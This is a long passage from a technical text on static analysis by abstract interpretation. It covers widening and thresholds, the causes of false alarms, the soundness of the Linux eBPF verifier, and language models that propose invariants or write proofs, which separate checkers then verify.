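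More precise information about the starting values can also make the result less precise. In an example of Miné's, a loop adds 2 to V as long as V ≤ 50. If V starts anywhere from 1 to 52, the range [1, 52] is already stable, so widening leaves it unchanged. If V starts at exactly 1, the upper bound rises in the first round, and widening removes the bound entirely. A decreasing iteration would repair this case, but no widening avoids the problem in general. Patrick Cousot proved that in any domain where sets can grow forever, giving the widening operator a larger first argument must sometimes produce a smaller result.

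Language models often revise code by adding a branch for an idle command, a reset or an undo step. If an alarm appears after such an edit, the edit may still be harmless, and the first thing to try is a better list of thresholds. Similarly, if someone generates several versions of a program and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, that version may just have loops that suit the widening. The examples above are small programs written by people, and we don't know how often this happens with generated code.

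### Where and when to widen

Widening at one place in each cycle of the control-flow graph is enough to make the iteration stop, as *Decoupling the ascending and descending phases in Abstract Interpretation* (2022) explains, and widening at more places would only lose precision. The usual choice is the top of the loop. Miné compares two choices for a loop that counts X from 0 up to 40. If the analyzer widens at the top, the test X < 40 comes next and limits X to [0, 39] inside the loop. If it widens just after the test, X has no upper bound there, which makes the analysis of the rest of the loop less precise too.

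Waiting a round or two before widening often helps. Many controllers have a flag V that is 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one. Immediate widening drops V's upper bound because it rises from 0 to 1. After a delay of one round, the range [0, 1] is already stable. For the ten-litre tank, a delay of ten rounds would make widening unnecessary.

Sometimes the first round differs enough that the analyzer should keep it separate. Suppose a variable W is unknown until the program sets it to 0 in the first round, and every round then adds 1. If the analyzer merges the states before and after the first round, it loses all information about W. Analyzing the first round separately, which is called unrolling, lets it find that W ≥ 1 for all later rounds.

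For short loops, unrolling can replace widening. Eva, the analyzer that Li and colleagues ran on model-written harnesses, can unroll loops automatically. Frama-C's *eva manual 33.0 Arsenic* recommends trying automatic unrolling first and describes a limit of up to a few hundred iterations as suitable in most cases. A wrong limit makes the analysis slower or less precise, but it can't make the result unsound.

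Without widening, the order in which the analyzer applies the rules affects only the number of rounds, as long as no rule is left out forever. Widening can make the result depend on the order too, because different bounds may look unstable at different moments. Analyzers usually follow the order of the program text and finish an inner loop before continuing with the outer one. They can also mix the widening and narrowing phases. *Efficiently intertwining widening and narrowing*, introduced in 2015, describes an operator that narrows while the sets are shrinking and widens otherwise, so the analyzer can regain precision at one place before the loss has spread to others.

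Nested loops are one reason to use such an operator. The analyzer normally analyzes the inner loop until its set of states is stable, and repeats this in every round of the outer loop. Because of widening, the inner result can shrink even though its input has grown. *Efficiently intertwining widening and narrowing* (2015) points out that ordinary narrowing is reliable only on sequences that keep shrinking, so the analyzer has to be able to switch back to widening. Nesting also multiplies the work. If three nested loops need five rounds each, the analyzer may go through the innermost code 125 times.

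### Where the thresholds come from

The simplest source of candidates is the program text. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) uses every constant in the program, plus the smallest and largest machine integers. For the tank program, the constants are 0, 1 and 10. The 1 is useless, but it adds only a few rounds. The limits in the safety query are also good candidates. For example, if t ≥ 11 is unsafe, 10 is worth trying because it is the largest safe value.

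For array accesses, Miné suggests using the array sizes as thresholds, possibly plus or minus 1. For overflow, he suggests powers of two, because the true maximum is usually far below the overflow limit, and a bound within a factor of two is often enough. Powers of two also suit updates like x := 0.5x + 3, where the limit of x doesn't appear in the code. The update raises the upper bound to 3, which is rounded up to 4. The next update raises it to 5, which is rounded up to 8, and it stays there.

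Miné used such a list in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* to analyze a 132,000-line avionics program that predates language models. The program's main loop runs 3.6 million times. With all its domains enabled, the analyzer needed 72 passes over that loop and raised six alarms.

A person or a language model can also suggest thresholds for a particular loop. A bad suggestion is harmless, because the analyzer tests each bound before relying on it. Eva accepts written loop invariants as well, and intersects them with the widened set. A false invariant would remove reachable states, so someone has to prove each invariant before anyone relies on the verdict.

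### Function summaries

When a program calls a function from many places, the analyzer can save time by analyzing the function once and reusing the result. It gives each variable a second copy that keeps the value from the start of the call, then looks for relations between old and new values. If the tank program had a separate function for the pump step, with r and t before the call and r′ and t′ after it, the summary could be

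r′ + t′ = r + t and r − 1 ≤ r′ ≤ r

The equation has four variables, so an octagon can't store it, but a polyhedron can. Summaries can also lose information. Miné's example is a function that sets Y to the largest of X, Y and 0. In the polyhedral summary, the new Y is at least as large as each of the three but has no upper limit. When a caller passes in 3 and 5, the analysis therefore can't conclude that the result is at most 5.

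Recursive functions call themselves, so the analyzer may never reach the last call. By default, Eva uses a written specification for the recursive calls without verifying it. If the model that wrote the function also wrote the specification, the proof depends on the model having written the specification correctly.

### Alternatives to widening

Policy iteration solves equations for the bounds directly. In Monniaux and Seidl's altered loop, the upper bound x of the counter satisfies

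x = max(0, x, min(x, N − 1) + 1, x/2)

with one term each for the start, the idle step, the increment and the halving. The method picks one term and solves the simpler equation. Choosing the first term gives x = 0. But for x = 0 and N ≥ 1, the increment term equals 1, so 0 is too small, and the method switches to that term. The equation x = min(x, N − 1) + 1 gives x = N, which also satisfies the full equation. The method never picks the same combination of terms twice, so it must stop, although large programs have a great many combinations. Monniaux and Seidl show that it needs no widening for integers or floating-point numbers, and they extend it to octagons. It finds the least solution only for certain kinds of equations. Zuo and colleagues take another route and have a constraint solver search for the smallest inductive set. Their method solved up to 86 percent more benchmark problems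 than methods that join until nothing changes.

### Checking the result separately

We can confirm that the final set A contains every reachable state, however we found it, by checking that it is inductive. That is, A must contain every starting state, and no rule may lead from a state in A to one outside it.

For the tank program, A consists of the states with r + t = 10 and 0 ≤ r ≤ 10. We can do the check by hand. The starting state, (10, 0), is in A, and both rules keep the sum at 10. The pump requires r ≥ 1, so the new r lies between 0 and 9. The return rule requires t ≥ 1, which means r ≤ 9, so the new r lies between 1 and 10.

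The check takes one pass over the rules and uses no widening or thresholds. It therefore catches mistakes in the search, which is the more complicated part of the analyzer. Similarly, in Baldan and colleagues' proof system for abstract interpretation, the rules for widening and narrowing make proofs easier to find but don't make any new facts provable.

A separate program, such as a constraint solver, can do the check by searching for a state in A from which some rule leads out of A. It should use its own translation of the code, because if it reuses the analyzer's transfer functions and one of them ignores an assignment, the resulting incorrect set will pass the check. Machine-checked analyzers, covered in a later section, address this problem more thoroughly.

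A set can also fail the check even though it contains every reachable state, as t ≤ 10 does by itself. Rounding can cause the same failure when the analyzer computes its bounds in floating point. In the avionics analysis, Miné avoided this by slightly enlarging unstable bounds so that the final set would pass.

The check is especially useful after an edit, because the old invariant may still hold. The analysis of the pump alone found r + t = 10 with r between 0 and 10. When a model adds the return rule, the analyzer can test this set against the new rule before searching again. The set passes, so the analyzer avoids the false alarm from the decreasing iteration. If the model adds the flush rule instead, the set fails because the rule turns (3, 7) into (3, 12), and the analyzer must search again.

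## Reading the verdict and resolving false alarms

When the search stops, the analyzer has an abstract set a that contains every reachable state. If γ(a) does not intersect the unsafe region U, the program is safe under the stated assumptions. For the tank program, the octagon analysis ends with r + t = 10 and r ≥ 0. The unsafe condition t ≥ 11 would require r ≤ −1, which contradicts r ≥ 0, so the intersection is empty.

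An interval analysis with the thresholds 0 and 10 ends with r ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0, and no upper bound on either. The state r = 0, t = 11 lies in both this set and the unsafe region, so the analyzer raises an alarm, although the program can never reach that state.

A run of the analyzer can end in three ways:

- **Proved safe.** The set is stable and does not overlap the unsafe region.
- **Not proved.** The set is stable but overlaps the unsafe region. Some execution may be unsafe, or the overlap may consist only of states that the program never reaches.
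- **Unfinished.** The analyzer ran out of time or memory while the set was still growing. The set may lack reachable states, so even an empty intersection proves nothing.

Only the first outcome is a result about the program. People often read "not proved" as "unsafe", and some tools encourage this by giving the second and third outcomes the same error message.

### Testing for emptiness with several domains

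The emptiness test is routine for a single domain. It takes a few comparisons for intervals, a shortest-path computation for octagons and a linear program for polyhedra. It is harder when an analyzer combines several domains, because the sets they describe may each be non-empty but have no value in common.

Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, traced years of false rejections to this problem. eBPF lets users load small programs into a running Linux kernel, and the kernel's verifier analyzes each program before it is loaded. For every register (a variable of the eBPF machine), the verifier keeps four ranges and a record of which bits must be 0 or 1.

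Suppose a register has the range [0, 15], its bits show that it equals 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the branch as possible and cut the range to [0, 10]. Combining this with the bits gave the impossible range [15, 10]. The verifier then reset the register to "any value" instead of marking the branch as unreachable. It kept analyzing code that never runs, which could lead it to reject the program. In one incident, valid programs from the networking tool Cilium failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections.

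The repair tests whether any value fits both the range and the bit pattern. Take the range [5, 11] and a bit pattern that allows only 4 and 12. The lowest value in the range, 5, does not fit the pattern, and the next value that does is 12, which is above 11, so no value satisfies both and the verifier can drop the branch. The full test covers all five domains in constant time and adds 1.48 percent to the verifier's running time on average. The mainline kernel already includes the test's central operation. The test can miss an empty set, which causes at worst a false alarm, but it must not declare a non-empty set empty, because the verifier would then discard reachable states.

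### Where the extra states come from

The table gives an example of each common cause, with a state that the analyzer admits but the program cannot reach.

| Cause | Example | Impossible state | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost relation | x in [0, 800] and y = 800 − x, stored as two ranges | x = 800, y = 800 | a relational domain |
| Join of separate cases | x is −1 or 1, stored as [−1, 1] | x = 0 | separate analysis of each case |
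| Widening | octagons without thresholds on the tank program | r = −1, t = 11 | thresholds, delayed widening, unrolling |
| Linearized product | z = x·y with x and y in [0, 10] | x = 5, y = 5, z = 50 | narrower ranges |
| Inputs too broad | a dial from 0 to 5, read as a byte q in [0, 255] | q = 255 | a check in the program, or a justified limit |

At x = y = 5, the linear bounds on the product allow any z from 0 to 50, although the true value is 25. The widest gap between the upper and lower bounds is half the product of the two ranges' widths, here 10 · 10 / 2 = 50. If the analyzer treats x in [0, 5] and x in [5, 10] separately, the widest gap falls to 25.

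Analysts often make input ranges overly broad on purpose. Bertrane and colleagues point out that an analysis can safely use the full range of the hardware register that samples a voltage, because well-designed software should cope with any value the register delivers. Suppose a controller adds the dial's value q to a tank that holds at most 5 litres. With q up to 255, the analyzer gets t ≤ 260 for the tank's level and raises an alarm. Either assuming q ≤ 5 in the query or adding a line to the program that ignores values above 5 removes the alarm, but only the added line gives a proof that still holds if the dial fails. With generated code, it is usually better to ask the model for that line.

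### Splitting cases

Suppose a program sets x to −1 or 1 and later divides by x. If the analyzer joins the two cases before the division, it gets the range [−1, 1], which contains 0, so it warns of a division by zero. If it joins them after the division, neither case contains 0 and the warning disappears. The analyzer has to separate the cases before the first join, because any sound split of [−1, 1] must include a case that allows x = 0.

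Baldan and colleagues state a general condition for such reasoning, which they call density. An analyzer that has proved a fact about each piece may conclude that it holds for their join only if every value in the join already belongs to one of the pieces. The pieces "negative" and "positive" in their sign domain fail this condition, because joining them adds 0. For integers, the ranges [−4, −1] and [0, 4] meet it, because every integer from −4 to 4 lies in one of them.

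Each split can double the number of cases, so it makes sense to split only where an alarm can be traced to a join. The alarm for the division above concerns x = 0, so the place to start is the last point where the cases x = −1 and x = 1 were still separate.

### Working backwards from an alarm

Another remedy is to start at the unsafe state and apply the rules in reverse. The interval analysis of the tank program admits the unsafe state (0, 11). The pump could have produced this state from (1, 10). The return rule could have produced it only from (−1, 12), which the forward analysis excludes because r ≥ 0. Repeating this step from (1, 10) gives the twelve states from (0, 11) to (11, 0) and no others. The starting state (10, 0) is not among them, so no execution reaches (0, 11).

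That settles one state, but the overlap also contains (0, 12), (1, 11) and infinitely many others. To cover them together, the analyzer can run the reversed rules on abstract sets. Every state in the overlap has r ≥ 0 and t ≥ 11, so r + t is at least 11. The rules preserve this sum whether they run forward or backward. A backward octagon analysis therefore keeps the constraint r + t ≥ 11, which the start state does not satisfy, so the alarm is false.

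If the backward search reaches a starting state, it yields a candidate execution to test. With the flush rule from the first section, the alarm state (3, 12) leads back to (3, 7), and from there through seven pump steps to (10, 0). The corresponding commands are "pump" seven times and then "flush", and running the real program on them puts twelve litres into the tank.

Such a run proves the violation even if the analyzer has bugs, as long as the inputs satisfy the query's assumptions. The commands can come from any source, including a language model. If the run stays safe, the alarm remains unresolved, because the path found by the abstract search may be impossible while another path is unsafe.

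### When an abstraction loses nothing

Some abstractions discard information without affecting the result. For a step f, a domain is complete if every set of states S satisfies

α(f(S)) = α(f(γ(α(S))))

On the left, we run the step on the real states and abstract the results. On the right, we abstract the states first, run the step on every state the abstract set represents, and abstract again. If the two sides are equal, the information lost in the first abstraction didn't matter for this step.

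Doubling is complete for ranges, because the smallest and largest results depend only on the smallest and largest inputs. Squaring is not complete, since for S = {−1, 1} the left side is [1, 1] and the right side is [0, 1]. The test x ≤ 1 is not complete either. For S = {0, 2}, the left side is [0, 0], while the right side is [0, 1] because the range [0, 2] also contains 1. This explains the earlier example in which a program doubled x and then tested x ≤ 1. Doubling left a gap in the set at 1, which did not affect the precision of the result until the test.

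If every step is complete, the analyzer uses the best transfer functions, and no widening is necessary, the final result is α(R), the smallest abstract set containing the reachable states. In the tank program, the pump step is not complete for intervals. Applying it to the eleven reachable states gives t in [1, 10], but applying it to the box around them gives t in [1, 11].

A safety proof needs less than α(R). Any inductive set that contains the reachable states and avoids U will do. An alarm on a safe program therefore has one of three explanations:

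1. The domain cannot store any set that contains R and avoids U. Ranges fail in this way if R = {−1, 1} and the unsafe value is 0.
2. The domain can store such a set, but none that is inductive. This is the case for the tank program with intervals, where the box of 121 states avoids the unsafe region but the pump leads out of it.
3. The domain can store an inductive set that avoids U, but the search missed it. This happened to the octagon analysis without thresholds.

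More thresholds help only in the third case. In the other two, the analyzer needs a different domain or a split.

Once a range is too wide, later steps can widen it further or narrow it again. If the upper bound on x is 1 too high, doubling x ten times makes it 1,024 too high, but a later test such as x ≤ 100 may remove the whole excess. The alarm can therefore appear far from the step that lost the information. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents bpfix, a tool that searches the eBPF verifier's log for that earlier step. In one program, the verifier rejected a read from a network packet, and its error message mentioned only that read. The source code had checked the packet's length correctly, but the compiler had merged two branches in a way that meant the verifier no longer recorded that a register held a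 pointer into the packet.

For each safe program, some domain raises no false alarm. It needs only two elements, the set R and "any state". But building it requires knowing R and showing that R avoids U, which is the safety proof itself. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can find a suitable domain for every safe program and also recognize every unsafe one.

### Tailoring an analyzer to one family of programs

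Although no analyzer can avoid false alarms on all programs, Astrée came close on the flight-control code it was designed for. On the largest program in Miné's 2004 measurements, octagons and symbolic simplification together reduced false alarms from 804 to zero.

Bertrane and colleagues also describe its use on the primary fly-by-wire software of commercial airplanes and on a safety unit in the docking software of the Jules Verne cargo spacecraft. They write that such analyzers are often specific to one field of application, because designers must make them succeed on the programs their users care about. Tailoring the analyzer took specialists, but it was worthwhile because the programs were similar and stayed in service for a long time. One-off programs have no shared features to tailor an analyzer to, but a company that has a model write hundreds of controllers in one restricted style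 could take the same approach.

### eBPF: when a false alarm blocks the program

Programmers who write eBPF extensions can't adjust the analyzer. The kernel's verifier checks each program at load time and rejects any it can't prove safe. It also rejects a program if the analysis is unfinished after processing a million instructions. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) counts 72 commits that work around rejections of safe programs in three eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran.

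A typical false alarm appears in *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026). A program stores two records consecutively in an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up x bytes, with x between 0 and 800, and the program allows the second to use the remaining 800 − x. The second record can never extend past byte 800, but the verifier stores only separate ranges for its starting position and length. Both ranges are [0, 800], so the verifier adds them to get [0, 1600] and rejects the program. As in the tank program, the proof requires knowing that two variables have a fixed sum, which separate ranges can't represent.

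*Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Gershuni, Amit and colleagues, 2019) presents PREVAIL, a verifier that uses a relational domain throughout. PREVAIL describes each pointer as a memory region plus an offset, which simplifies the relations it must track. To show that an 8-byte write at offset x stays within a packet, an analysis of raw addresses needs start + x + 8 ≤ end, which relates three variables. With offsets, the condition is x + 8 ≤ length, which relates only two, so a zone can store it as x − length ≤ −8.

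On 111 real programs, Gershuni and colleagues found intervals too imprecise, while octagons and polyhedra were too slow and no more precise than zones. On 81 further programs, they got one false alarm. No program took longer than 5.2 seconds. PREVAIL also handles loops, which the Linux verifier didn't support at the time. PREVAIL joins paths, whereas the Linux verifier analyzes each one separately, which means about n² paths for two consecutive string comparisons of up to n characters each.

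PREVAIL proved some safe programs that Linux had rejected, but it is hard to tell from the evaluation how common these are, because programmers had adapted most of the test programs to the Linux verifier. Zones also don't help with the 800-byte buffer, because they store differences and the proof needs a sum, which an octagon could store. According to *PREVAIL: Understanding the Windows eBPF Verifier* (2023), the Windows version of eBPF uses PREVAIL. Hamza and Zavalia (2025) present a newer verifier based on types in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, and it outperformed PREVAIL on most industrial benchmarks.

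The other approach keeps the kernel's simple domains and adds a more precise argument only where a check fails. Hao Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, submitted such a system, BCF, to the Linux developers. When the verifier is about to reject a program, BCF proceeds as follows:

1. It traces back from the failed check to the instructions that influence it.
2. It goes forward through these instructions again and records exact formulas instead of ranges. For the buffer program, the condition for an error is 0 ≤ x ≤ 800 and x + (800 − x) > 800.
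3. It sends this condition to a constraint solver outside the kernel. If no x satisfies it, the solver returns a proof.
4. The kernel checks the proof step by step and continues with the more precise information.

The proof for the buffer program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step simplifies x + (800 − x) to 800, and 20 of the other steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The kernel's safety depends on the correctness of the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, rather than that of the solver, which has more than 500,000. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker and wrote a replacement with a machine-checked correctness proof.

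With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79 percent) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The longest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took less than three seconds to check. But the 512 programs are not independent. To find false rejections, Sun compiled the same sources with different compilers and settings, which produced 1,588 files, and removed those that led to the same analysis. Sun agreed with the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov that many of the failures looked alike. The share of distinct false alarms that BCF resolves could therefore be higher or lower than 79 percent. Sun's method also shows that compiling the same source differently can change the verdict.

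One of his examples shows how a program can contain the right check and still fail verification. The program copies a number into a second register and checks that the copy is at most 499. The verifier doesn't apply this limit to the original, so after an operation that caps the original at 511, it reports a possible access to byte 511 of a 501-byte value.

### eBPF programs from language models

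Most of this evidence concerns programs that people wrote, but *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust. Of 561 translations, 520 passed the kernel verifier, but only 299 passed a check that they behaved like the original, and 273 passed both checks and a policy against unsafe Rust constructs. By having models repeatedly repair rejected translations, Heimdall produced translations proven equivalent to the originals for 109 of 115 programs.

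The kernel verifier rejected only 7 percent of these model-written programs, and errors in behaviour it does not check were far more common. The rejection rate may be higher for programs written from scratch, because a translator can copy the structure of an original that already passed the verifier. The 7 percent includes an unknown number of programs with real errors.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections of human-written code, taken from online questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. They classify 191 as program bugs because the repair changed the program's source. In the other 44 cases, the source was correct and the fault lay with the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). These figures may understate false alarms, because programmers sometimes add a redundant check just to satisfy the verifier, and this classification counts that edit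 as a bug fix.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models can repair rejected programs. Each of the 75 tasks came with tests of the program's behaviour, so a model could not succeed by deleting the code that caused the rejection. The table shows how many programs each model repaired in one attempt, first with the verifier's raw log and then with bpfix's account of where the proof was lost.

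| Model | Raw log | bpfix diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |

Stronger models would probably repair more with either kind of message. But all three improved, which suggests that an analyzer used with a code generator should report where it lost the necessary fact as well as where it stopped.

### Letting a model suggest and the analyzer decide

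Sometimes an alarm is false because the analyzer lacks a fact about the program. A language model can propose the missing fact, and a verifier can check it. *Preguss* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a system for C programs. For each alarm from an analyzer such as Eva, the system gives a model the function in question and the functions it calls. The model writes conditions for them, and a deductive verifier tries to prove that the error cannot occur. If the proof fails, the model can revise its conditions, up to a fixed number of attempts.

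In an example from the Preguss paper, a function returns its argument unchanged. One caller passes 1 and divides by the result, while another passes 0 and doesn't divide. An analysis that merges the two calls concludes that the function may return 0 in both, so it raises a false alarm at the division. The missing fact is that the result equals the argument. A model shown the division might instead require the argument to be non-zero, which would remove the first alarm but cause a new one at the harmless call with 0. Preguss therefore doesn't let the model add requirements on the arguments of called functions at this stage.

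In other cases, such a requirement is appropriate. A function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer overflows for −2^31, because 2^31 is too large for the type. If the function requires x > −2^31, the verifier checks every caller and finds any that passes this value. The requirement moves the check to the callers without hiding the error. This works only if the system finds all the callers, and Wang and colleagues warn that C's function pointers can hide some of them. They present a design and leave its evaluation to later work.

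Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025), in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, give the model only choices that cannot make the result unsound. Their analyzer, llmaam, traces which functions a program can call and which values can reach them. Whenever it has to store a value, it gives the value a label and asks a model which details the label should include. It then merges values that have the same label. If a program calls a function first with 1 and then with 2, and both values share a label, the analyzer concludes that either call may receive either number. Separate labels avoid this but can make the analysis larger. An existing theorem guarantees that the result is sound for any choice of labels from a finite set.

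In tests on four very small programs, llmaam ran three times on each, using GPT-4o-mini. Its results were compared with those of fixed labelling strategies by the number of abstract states, where fewer states mean a more precise result. On two programs, llmaam equalled the best fixed strategy. On the other two, the quality of the model's choices varied a good deal from run to run. Its runs produced 133, 153 and 272 states on the third program, compared with 203 for the best fixed strategy, and 199, 268 and 281 on the fourth, compared with 179.

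llmaam doesn't track numerical ranges, but Wei and colleagues suggest using models in the same way to group variables for relational domains and to decide where to split cases. Thresholds and template expressions are equally safe to delegate. The input assumptions are not, and this is why EVIDENT had to check its model-written harnesses for missing inputs. When a model controls only the precision, the analyzer can even try several of its suggestions and intersect the results without losing soundness.

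## When a "safe" verdict is wrong

A language model that controls only precision cannot cause a wrong "safe" verdict as long as the analyzer is sound. The soundness theorem says that a stable abstract set contains every reachable state if each transfer function covers everything that the corresponding step can do on the real machine. If the analyzer's programmers made a mistake in a transfer function or left out part of the language, the theorem doesn't apply, and the analyzer may return "safe" for an unsafe program, even when the assumptions and the unsafe region are correct.

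### How the software can depart from the theorem

| Failure | Example | How it shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty transfer function | the analyzer computes [a, b] − [c, d] as [a − c, b − d] | a real run produces a value outside the computed range | sample values from wide ranges, or have a solver search for a counterexample |
| Arithmetic treated as exact | 250 + 10 is 260 in the analysis but 4 in an 8-bit variable | values leave the computed set near the limits of a type, or after many roundings | run with extreme inputs and for many rounds |
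| Skipped language feature | the analyzer ignores that two names refer to one Python list | a variable changes although the analyzer treats it as constant | read the tool's exclusions, and plant a fault that uses the feature |
| Different compiler or runtime | the compiler deletes an overflow check | the installed program misbehaves where the analyzed source looks safe | test the installed program, built with the same compiler and settings |

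Suppose a C programmer writes the test `x + 1 < x` to catch signed overflow, expecting the sum to wrap around to a negative number. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so an optimizing compiler may treat the test as always false and remove it. An analyzer that models wrap-around would then treat the program as protected by a check that the compiled code no longer contains.

The easiest test compares the analyzer's sets with real executions. For the tank program, a tester can log r and t at the top of the loop and check every pair against r + t = 10 and 0 ≤ r ≤ 10. One pair outside this set proves that either the analyzer or an assumption is wrong. *Checkification* (2025) automates such comparisons. If every pair fits, the test may still have missed a rare error, as in ordinary testing.

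Tests that use only ranges containing a single number would not detect the fault in the table's subtraction. For example, the subtraction correctly computes [3, 3] − [8, 8] as [−5, −5]. But when both ranges are [0, 10], it returns [0, 0], although the difference can be anything from −10 to 10.

Random programs can contain constructs that a tester might not think of. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Csmith, which generates random C programs for testing compilers, led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, the platform that includes Eva. These bugs may not all have caused false "safe" verdicts, and the paper questions how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. Anyone who analyzes generated code already has a similar supply of test programs, and can run them and compare the results with the analyzer's verdicts.

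Comparing two analyzers doesn't require running the program, but a disagreement doesn't show which one is correct, as *Checkification* points out. It is more useful to have a second tool check the first one's invariant, as in the earlier tank program example. *Correctness Witness Validation by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) describes how an abstract interpreter can validate another tool's invariants, and use them to speed up its own analysis, without trusting them.

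This approach also deals with rounding inside the analyzer. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, note that nobody had formally verified any zonotope reachability tool, and that such tools round at every operation. They use fast floating-point software to find a set of states that a controller can always keep the system in. The software also returns numbers for proving that one zonotope lies inside another. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for computer-controlled physical systems, then checks the result with its own rules. A rounding error can make this check fail, but it can't produce a false proof. The robot experiments described earlier had no such check.

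Testing can't cover every language feature, so the list of exclusions matters. *CrossCheck I* (2026), which presents a checker for proofs about how many resources a program can use when it runs, gives a good example of such a list. The proof assistant Lean accepts all 499 of the paper's theorems, but the paper still lists what they leave out, including the translation from C or C++ and the parser that reads the certificates. For generated code, a short script can search each program for excluded features and return any program that uses them to the model. A tool that silently skips what it can't handle is dangerous, and a later section reports an audit that found this defect in a translator.

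### Proving the Linux kernel's range analysis

The most thoroughly studied case is the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. If it wrongly accepts a program, an attacker may be able to read or change kernel memory. In Linux 5.19, the code that tracks register values was about 2,100 lines long and had already caused several well-known security holes.

Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, built a tool called Agni that checks this part. Let f be an eBPF instruction with two inputs and g the kernel's transfer function for it. A constraint solver looks for abstract values a₁ and a₂ and concrete values x₁ and x₂ such that

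x₁ ∈ γ(a₁), x₂ ∈ γ(a₂), and f(x₁, x₂) ∉ γ(g(a₁, a₂))

Such values are a counterexample, because the instruction can produce a result that the kernel's analysis excludes. If the solver proves that none exist, g is sound. For a conditional jump, the inputs must stay in the abstract sets of the branch they take. Agni derives the formula for g automatically from the kernel's C code, so developers can repeat the proof when the code changes.

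Agni covered 36 instructions in 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. It found 27 previously unknown bugs, which unrelated kernel changes later fixed. In each case, the analysis computed a set that was too small. For about 97 percent of the mismatches, Agni also generated an eBPF program of at most three instructions on which the analysis and the real execution disagree. For version 5.19, Agni proved all 36 instructions sound. It left out multiplication because the formula was too hard for the solver.

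That proof needed one extra condition. Some transfer functions were unsound by themselves, but a cleanup step at the end of every operation prevented the errors from appearing in real programs. In a simplified 8-bit example, suppose the analyzer stores a signed range of [0, 127] and an unsigned range of [0, 255] for a variable. The value 5 fits both. A transfer function that copies the unsigned upper bound into the signed range sets the signed upper bound to −1, because the bit pattern for 255 means −1 in a signed variable. The new signed range excludes 5. The copy is harmless if the cleanup step has already used the signed range to cut the unsigned one to [0, 127].

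A change to the cleanup step can expose such errors. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, found them in six operators, the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of bitwise "and", "or" and "exclusive or". The errors also slowed Agni, which had to check each operator together with the cleanup step. As kernel developers made that step more complex, Agni's running time grew from a few hours to 36 hours, and for later versions the solver stopped after weeks without a result. Repairing the six operators let Agni check each operator and the cleanup step separately, which cut the running time to minutes in most cases, according to a talk summary from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024). According to Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni*, the tool is now part of the kernel's continuous integration,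 the automatic tests that accompany changes to the code.

The proofs now extend to version 7.1-rc1, but Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that these proofs assume at least one value fits all of a register's ranges and its bit pattern. This assumption fails on a branch that can never run, which led to the false rejections described in the previous section. This failure did not lead the kernel to accept unsafe programs, because leaving out states on such a branch does no harm.

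Besides tracking values, the verifier must follow pointers and explore paths correctly. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) called a proof of the whole verifier an open problem and a huge undertaking, since the verifier's code changes with every release. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) adds one missing piece, a machine-checked proof for multiplication in the domain of known and unknown bits.

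### Analyzers that come with a proof

Agni checks an existing analyzer piece by piece. Other researchers write the analyzer and its soundness proof together in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof then covers the search for a fixed point as well as the transfer functions.

*Formal Verification of a C Value Analysis Based on Abstract Interpretation* (2013) verifies a value analysis for C in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. It contains no proof about widening, because a verified function checks afterwards that the result is stable.

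This work led to Verasco, which Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues presented in 2015. It analyzes most of the C language, except recursion and dynamic memory allocation, and includes relational domains. Verasco works with CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof, so Verasco's verdicts also hold for the compiled program. This rules out the compiler failure listed in the table above. *Verified Functional Programming of an Abstract Interpreter* (2021) presents an analyzer for a much smaller language, with numerical domains for machine integers.

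Such proofs used to take experts months or years, but language models can now write them much faster. In *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2026) built an abstract interpreter with the help of GPT-6 Astra. Rust's borrow checker rejects programs that might use a reference to freed memory. For each reference, the analyzer computes a set of places it may point to. This domain isn't numerical, but its transfer functions have to meet the same soundness condition as those for numbers.

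The researchers themselves wrote the analyzer, the definitions, the theorems and about 100 pages of paper proofs. The model turned these into about 61,000 lines of Rocq in around two weeks. Rocq rejects any incorrect step, so nobody has to trust the model's proofs. People still have to read the definitions and theorems, because Rocq would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

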